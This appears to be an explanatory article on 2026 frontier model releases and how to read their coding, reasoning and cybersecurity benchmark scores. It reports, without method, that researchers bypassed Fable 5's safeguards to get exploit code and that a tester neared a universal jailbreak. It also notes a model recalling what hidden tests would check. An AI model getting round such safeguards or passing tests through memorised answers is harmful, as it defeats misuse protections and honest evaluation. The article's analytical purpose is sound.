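# Jumps in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity scores at frontier model releases, and what they mean for oversight

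## What a model release reports, and why a jump matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and release new ones every few months. With each release, the developer publishes scores on standard tests so that customers, rivals and governments can compare the new model with earlier ones. Scores usually improve somewhat, but several releases in 2026 brought much sharper rises in software engineering, academic reasoning and breaking into computer systems. A rise in hacking skill matters even to people who never use the model, because an attacker with access to it could use it to attack their bank or hospital.

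On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Eleven partner organizations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software got access so that they could start fixing flaws before comparable models spread. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases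 Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the company had gone from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguard to a public version in under three months.

### What a developer publishes

The main tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A coding benchmark might contain several hundred repair tasks from real software projects, each with automatic checks, and a model's score is the share of tasks that pass. Developers run dozens of benchmarks on a new model and report some of the results, called headline scores, in the launch announcement.

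Many of these tests now measure AI agents. An agent is a model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and use the results to choose its next step, until the task is done or time runs out. While a chatbot can explain a bug to a programmer, an agent can also change the code, run the checks and try something else if they fail. During early testing of Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, the payments company Stripe told Anthropic that it had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Being able to keep trying also helps an attacker, because breaking into a system takes many steps and failed attempts.

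Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 is typical. It opens with the claim that the model leads on nearly all the benchmarks tried, and a table comparing its scores with competitors' scores. It then gives examples from different fields: Stripe's code, a Pokémon game that the model finished from screenshots alone, and a drug-design project. The rest covers customer comments, safeguards, price and terms of access. Some of these parts are much stronger evidence than others. Another laboratory can repeat a benchmark run if it can get the tasks, but few people outside Stripe can check the story about its code, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

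Even the table needs careful reading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November model, compares its results on 14 benchmarks with those of two earlier Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Three of the 14 rows have no figures for the OpenAI or Google model. In the two cybersecurity rows, the Fable 5.2 column gives the results of Mythos 5.2, a version that the public cannot use. According to a note under the table, each company's score on one of those two tests comes from a different set of tasks, so the scores in that row are not directly comparable.

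The fuller record is the system card, where a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, and the chapter on general capabilities starts only on page 251. The earlier chapters cover topics such as help in making chemical or biological weapons, skill at cyberattack, responses to harmful requests, and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Another chapter covers the model's possible welfare.

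A system card is a company's account of its own product. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, so one row of a table may contain numbers that different companies measured under different conditions.

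Cards also change after release. Anthropic (2026) corrected the June card twice in its first three weeks. Most of the corrections were small, such as fixes to chart labels, but a more significant one on 25 June changed the summary of alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts in harmful ways nobody intended, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. In September Anthropic reported that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low rather than very low. Anyone comparing that rating with the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change.

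### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

Suppose a popular front-door lock springs open if someone lifts the handle while pressing on the keyhole. The defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a product do something it should not. The trick, or a tool that performs it reliably, is an exploit. Until the maker learns of the defect, it cannot offer a replacement part, and anyone who knows the trick can enter any house with that lock. A software flaw that the program's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to repair it. Once they learn of it, they can issue a patch, but each copy of the program remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

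The problem is worse with software than with locks because the same code may run on millions of machines, and an attacker can reach many of them from another continent. Flaws can also go unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusual security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

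Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the difference matters when a developer reports a jump. Many flaws are of little use alone, but Mythos Preview linked several in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, into a chain that took an attacker from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. In June OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not build a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions.

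Defenders need both skills as well. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of researchers who break into a server to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw in it. They use the same methods as an attacker for a different purpose, and a model often cannot infer that purpose from the request. This is why so much of the argument over these models is about who may use them.

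### The releases of 2026

Anthropic calls models at about the level of Mythos Preview or above "Mythos-class". Since June it has released each of them in two forms with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In Fable, the form for general use, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology and redirect many of them to a weaker model, which at the June launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards lifted.

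One set of weights can therefore produce two very different cyber scores. With the safeguards on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers them. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 performs far better than Opus 4.8, according to the June system card. A gap between Fable and Mythos models of the same number thus comes from the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, is a specialized model based on GPT-6. According to Shao, OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to be better at security work and to refuse less of it, so a gap between GPT-6 Cyber and the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra may come from skill or from willingness.

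| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Partner organizations only |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | General release |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | General release; offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Vetted partners; offline from 12 June, back for some US organizations after 26 June |
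| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | A small group of trusted partners; general release from 9 July |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | General release |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Vetted users only |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | General release, in stages |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Selected security customers only |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | General release |
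| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Vetted users, by application |

Several of these dates mark the start of a staggered release. OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) a day before outside programmers could build on the model. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached ordinary users on 9 July, after OpenAI had limited it to a small group for two weeks at the US government's request. Astra went first to business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's September pair consists of a general model and one for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the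 life sciences.

The table shows when people got access to each model, not when the abilities first existed. Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger. The jump in cyber skill had therefore happened by April, and the June launch looks like a large advance compared with Opus 4.8 but a small one compared with Mythos Preview. The price clearly fell in June. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, a cut of 60 per cent in two months for at least the same skill.

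### Who oversees a release

The company that builds a model decides whether to release it and to whom, and the table shows that companies decide differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber skill. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", a level in its safety policy for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against misuse.

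Outside testers provide a check on such decisions, though they usually rely on the developer for access. They include METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testers can have little time, as when the UK institute had a brief initial window to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. It made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic considers outside findings but decides itself whether to launch.

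Governments can require a company to explain itself, and sometimes they can stop it. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has to satisfy. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

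When scores jump, all of these parties need to ask whether the gain is real and, if so, what should follow. A score can rise because the model has become more capable, because the test questions leaked into its training data, or because the testers allowed it more time and better tools. Even if the gain is real, the policy remains to be decided. The developer could withhold the model, sell it with some uses blocked, or give defenders a head start.

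Both questions mattered in the June shutdown. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concludes that the bypass exposed nothing unique to a Mythos-class model. If that is right, a model that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people was offline for almost three weeks because of an ability that was already commercially available in other models. The opposite mistake in April would have opened Mythos Preview to any paying customer while many of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

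## How a developer produces a headline score

Whether a gain is real depends first on how the developer produced the score. The developer chooses the tests, the model version, the software and time the model gets, how many attempts count, how answers are marked, and which rival scores to include in the launch table. Developers disclose most of these choices, often in footnotes, and some can move a score by ten points or more.

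### Choosing the tests

R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* counted the rows in which Mythos Preview beat the best rival figure in April, and put its median lead in those rows at 13.1 points. The count covers only the tests that Anthropic published. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style image questions it would normally report, because many of the images were in the training data. Leaving it out probably made the table more trustworthy, but readers could judge the omission only because Anthropic explained it.

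Developers also drop saturated tests, on which top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, slightly below Mythos Preview's 94.5%, and Anthropic said in June that it planned to stop reporting the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older cybersecurity tests for the same reason. Harder replacements show progress that the old tests would hide, but switching tests removes a common measure for comparing a new model with its predecessors.

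Companies publish some comparisons that their own models lose. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. However, several of the comparisons that Astra wins use OpenAI's internal tests of design, data science and database work, which outsiders cannot run.

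### Choosing the version of the model

Safeguards can change a model's score even on ordinary programming tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 practical command-line tasks. In June, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which the weaker Opus 4.8 then finished.

On some tests the weaker model handles every task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic published only a Mythos 5 result for that test. Several independent testing organizations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The November pair described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has the same design, so the problem could recur.

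The cyber results for Astra come from a version that most customers could not use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that they reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access in which vetted users face fewer restrictions, and "not the default production configuration". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, although at launch the ordinary product refused to write demonstration exploits. The score helps in judging what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, but it does not describe what a subscriber gets.

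OpenAI's table, like Anthropic's in November, lists some Mythos results under the Fable name. The figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, another exploit-building test, come from the Mythos versions. This is fairer to Anthropic than using the public models, because Astra also ran without its production safeguards.

Even a correct model name can cover several checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The newer one did better on cyber tasks and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published when they launched.

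### Harness, effort and budget

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it enforces limits. In April, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard time limits, and the model scored 82%. The limits are measured in elapsed time, so a model that reasons at length or runs on slow servers completes fewer steps. Anthropic then raised the limit to four hours, about four times the original, and used repaired versions of some faulty tasks, and the score rose to 92.1%.

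Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under both sets of conditions. OpenAI had already published its own figure, which it got with a specialized harness. The size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on which pair of numbers a reader compares:

| Conditions | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard limits, with OpenAI's published figure for GPT-5.4 | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
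| Standard limits, with Anthropic running both models | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 |
| Four-hour limit and repaired tasks, with Anthropic running both models | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 |

Mythos Preview is ahead in every row, so its first place is much more certain than the size of its lead. Anthropic used the smallest of the three leads in its summary table and noted that the comparison was inexact.

Tools can change a lead just as much. ScreenSpot-Pro asks a model to find small buttons and menus in screenshots of professional software. Without tools, Mythos Preview scored 79.5% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 57.7%. When Anthropic let both models use Python to crop and analyse the images, the scores rose to 92.8% and 83.1%. The tools helped the older model more, so the lead fell from 21.8 points to 9.7.

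The harness also includes the instructions a developer gives the model. For FrontierCode, which grades the quality of code changes, OpenAI gave Astra a message asking it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it took the message from its coding product and did not tune it for the test.

Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's highest score at any effort level. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the figure slightly, because the highest result probably benefited from chance. Cost is often the larger issue. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model 65 on the company's combined index, the highest of 74 models. The model wrote 275 million tokens to reach that score,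 against a median of 72.8 million, and averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task.

The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write while attempting a task. AISI caps its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and it expects that performance would still improve with more. AISI says that the lower cap understates what frontier models can do, and that recent models benefit most from a larger budget. A fixed cap can therefore make a real jump look smaller than it is.

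A test limit that mainly holds back the older model exaggerates the gain. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 recent flaws and reported 39.0% for Astra against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a sevenfold difference. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Sol's score is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure, which is still a large gain, but the table uses the 5.5% score, which roughly doubles the ratio.

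Developers can also put several copies of a model to work on one task. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In June a single copy of Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and a team of copies scored 93.3%. A team of Opus 4.8 copies scored 88.5%, slightly more than the newer model working alone. If a developer compared a team of copies of a new model with a single copy of an older one, part of the gain would come from using a team rather than from the new model.

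Sometimes a new model improves mainly by using fewer tokens, which the headline score doesn't show. Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp (86.9% versus 83.7%), but it used about a fifth as many tokens per task.

### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that it solves the task at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

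pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so its pass@12 is about 93%. The same model could therefore score 20% in one table and 93% in another.

The formula works for a single task, but it can mislead when applied to a benchmark's average. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If it had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so it must fail many tasks almost every time. Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four. OpenAI reports both measures for both models, so readers can compare them on the same number of attempts.

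ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and defines 16 steps on the way to a full exploit. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and counted every step achieved in any of them, so one complete exploit earned full marks for that flaw. Astra's score of 100% therefore means that it succeeded at least once on every flaw, but does not show that it would succeed on every attempt.

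Anthropic usually averages five runs, which estimates pass@1 with less noise than one run would and gives no extra credit for a single lucky success. The more useful measure depends on the task. An attacker can often see at once whether an exploit works and can keep trying, so pass@k is a fair guide to the danger if attempts are cheap and go unnoticed. Someone who asks for a medical summary may be unable to tell which of 12 answers is right, so pass@1 is the better guide.

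### How much could be luck

Scores vary between runs even with identical settings. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repair tasks with screenshots, and got scores from 56.4% to 61.4%.

The standard error measures the typical size of chance variation in a score. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap smaller than about twice that figure could easily be luck.

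Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The standard errors are √(0.808 × 0.192/500), or 1.8 points, and √(0.939 × 0.061/500), or 1.1 points. The rise of 13.1 points is more than six times the standard error of the difference, 2.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On a test with only 89 tasks, the same rise would be about 2.7 standard errors.

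GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on one of AISI's simulated attacks, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. The second rate is twice the first, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 21 percentage points. The 30-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so ten runs each are too few to tell the models apart on that attack.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks derived from only 19 programs. A model that succeeds on one version of a program will probably succeed on the others, so using n = 262 makes the result look more certain than it is. A small standard error also doesn't rule out other causes of a high score, such as leaked answers or a lenient grader.

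### Who marks the answers

Coding benchmarks usually run software tests that the new code must pass. Many mathematics and science benchmarks compare the model's answer with a known one. Both methods always score the same answer the same way, but neither works well for a proof or a long research report, so developers increasingly use another AI model to grade these.

One example is Mythos Preview's score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, which has six problems that require written proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each of the model's proofs in neutral form. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself then each marked the rewritten proof against a set of criteria. The lowest of the three marks counted, and Mythos Preview averaged 97.6% over ten attempts at each problem.

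Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, and one was marking its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that this could favour Mythos Preview, but points out that Gemini found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. The scoring rule also limits this risk. Because the lowest mark counts, a lenient Anthropic judge could not raise a score above Gemini's mark.

Mythos Preview's narrow lead over GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% in the same table, is less secure. To check its method, Anthropic also graded Opus 4.6 and got 42.3%. MathArena, the independent project whose method Anthropic had copied, had measured 47.0%. The 4.7-point difference between two runs of nearly the same procedure is about twice Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4, but much smaller than the rise of over 50 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

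Changing the judge can have a much larger effect. DRACO, a test of long research reports, originally used a Gemini model as its judge, but that model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Opus 4.6. The DRACO paper found that a different judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models. Rankings from a single judge may therefore be sound even when the scores can't be compared with those from another judge.

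Cyber tests sometimes use two checks. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, and an AI judge must then confirm that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI replaced the public grader of SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, after concluding that the grader could not reliably trace the cause of a crash. Sol's system card used the public grader, so the SEC-Bench Pro scores in the Sol and Astra cards are not directly comparable.

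### Figures for rival models

To compare its model with a rival's, a developer can copy the rival's published score or test the rival's model itself. The rival probably knows how to get the best from its own model, but it may have used different settings. A developer that runs the test can use the same settings for both models, but it may know less about the rival's model and gains nothing by making it look good. The two methods can produce different scores. Under standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% in OpenAI's test and 68.3% in Anthropic's.

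Testing a rival's model does not always show which model scores higher. In June Anthropic switched its Terminal-Bench runs to a harness called mini-SWE-agent, which had fewer timeouts. With that harness, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it and 83% when Anthropic ran the same configuration. With OpenAI's own harness it scored 83.4%. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, which is higher than the maintainer's result for GPT-5.5 but lower than the other two.

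Refusals also complicate these comparisons. When OpenAI ran Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it used Opus 5's answers to questions that Fable 5.1 refused. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the two models refused most of the questions. A missing score may therefore be due to a model's safeguards and not its skill.

### What an outsider needs to repeat the result

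Anthropic's June entry for Terminal-Bench is a nearly complete record. It gives the test version, harness, effort level, and time and memory limits. It also reports that the score is the average of five attempts at each of 89 tasks, 445 trials in all, and how often Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. To repeat the run exactly, an outsider would also need the checkpoint, the full instructions to the model and the token budget. A standard error would show how closely the new result should match the published one. When a model grades the answers, the table must identify that model and give its instructions. Each competitor's score needs the same details, along with the name of whoever ran the test.

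A developer's description of a test must also match how the test was run. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its description of BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, because the original included a grading change that was not yet in place for the published scores.

The public cannot check some results, even with a perfect description of how the developer ran the test. Half the problems in one of Mythos Preview's long-text tests exceeded the million-token limit of Anthropic's public API. In June, some questions in the no-tools version of Humanity's Last Exam took longer than the hour that the API allows. Only testers with special access from Anthropic can check those scores, or any score for a Mythos model.

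## What coding and academic-reasoning benchmarks measure

Even a reproducible score measures performance only on the tasks in the benchmark. Software tests and answer keys do not cover everything people want from a programmer or a scientist, and both contain enough errors to matter when scores are near the maximum.

### A SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench is the best-known family of coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes one of its tasks, which concerns Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites. Django's login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The developers fixed this by adding a check that stops the function early if the username or password is missing.

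The model gets an issue (a written report of the problem) and a copy of the repository (the project's full set of files) from before the fix, and has to produce a code change. The harness applies that change and runs two sets of tests that the model has never seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the real fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the real fix, so a failure there means the model broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and nobody reads its code.

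The original 2023 SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of them come from Django and 386 from SymPy, an algebra package, which together make up 54% of the tasks. A high score is good evidence of skill at fixing bugs in mature Python libraries, but weaker evidence of skill at designing a phone app.

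### Tests that reject correct solutions

Many of the original tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague to work from or their tests rejected valid fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of launch announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

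The main reason was an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail the issue never mentioned. In one task, a model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail.

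The fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible.

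A model can pass such a task by guessing what the project's developers would do, which is a real skill, or by remembering what they did. OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was evidence that models were remembering. In one Django task, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

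According to *SWE-bench*, a set of online notes on Mythos Preview's system card, the model kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 after Anthropic screened its April results for memorized fixes. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% is therefore probably mostly real. But the top of the scale no longer measures only the ability to repair software, so a future gain of two or three points would mean little. *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's page at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now carries the label "Flawed".

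### SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, built the benchmark's 731 tasks from actively maintained projects, and a typical fix changes several files. OpenAI found some leaked material in this benchmark too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The table combines figures from *Section 6* of the notes on the Mythos Preview card with a June comparison by R&D World (2026).

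| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 58.6% |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and by 24.4 on Pro. Much of the difference between these gains arises because Opus 4.6 started with a higher score on Verified, where it had only 19.2 points left to gain. Pro is more useful for comparing companies. The best rival score on Pro in April was GPT-5.4's 57.7%, about 20 points below Mythos Preview's. Two weeks later, GPT-5.5 raised OpenAI's score by less than a point.

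The gain also extended beyond Python. On a version of SWE-bench covering nine programming languages, Mythos Preview scored 87.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%. On the version with screenshots, Mythos Preview scored 59.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 27.1%.

Pro still relies on hidden tests of a particular code change, so it can also reject a good solution. Terminal-Bench reduces that risk by stating what the finished work must do. One task in version 4.0 is to build a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that runs at least 5,000 times as fast. According to the instructions, hidden checks will compare the replacement's answers with the original's and then time both. A model can write the code in any way that meets those conditions.

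Terminal-Bench also shows how much a saturated test can hide. The coding company Cognition published results on two versions when it launched its own model, SWE-2, in September. These are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026):

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
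| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

On version 2.1, only 4.5 points separate the six models, and SWE-2 comes first. On version 4, the gap between the best and worst is 37.6 points, and SWE-2 scores less than half as much as Astra. Someone who saw only the older test would conclude that all six were about equally good. Astra's lead over Sol is one point on the older test and more than 20 on version 4's harder tasks.

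### Would anyone merge the code?

Code can pass every test and still duplicate something the project already has, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in another. Maintainers, the people who run a software project, look for such problems before they merge a change into the project.

METR has studied whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests is good enough to merge. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after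 METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject the original human fixes.

Those changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, which, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work in response to comments. The rejection rate for a late-2026 model could be much lower. Still, the studies establish that a SWE-bench score does not measure the share of issues a project could hand over to a model.

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure the quality of code as well as whether it works. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Hidden tests check that the code works, and criteria written by maintainers cover its style, scope and fit with the project. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero.

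The stricter marking lowers scores sharply. In June, Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its lead over Opus 4.8 looked moderate on SWE-bench Pro, at about 11 points, but on FrontierCode it scored more than double Opus 4.8's 13.4%.

Scores on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, soon bunched together, and the eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set in October, with 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug also checks similar code nearby for it. The same eight models scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

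Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains models that compete with those it ranks. But the change lowered the score of its own model, SWE-2, from 50.0% to 23.9% and moved it from third place to sixth.

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest published figure in the launch comparisons. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The comparison is uneven because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, had already scored 45.5%, so Fable improved on the best earlier result by 3.6 points.

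Raising Fable 5.2's effort setting to the maximum did not improve its score. According to Anthropic's system card, it scored 45.7% at that setting and cost $44.70 per task, while the run that scored 49.1% cost $14.19 per task. Some of the 3.4-point difference may be chance.

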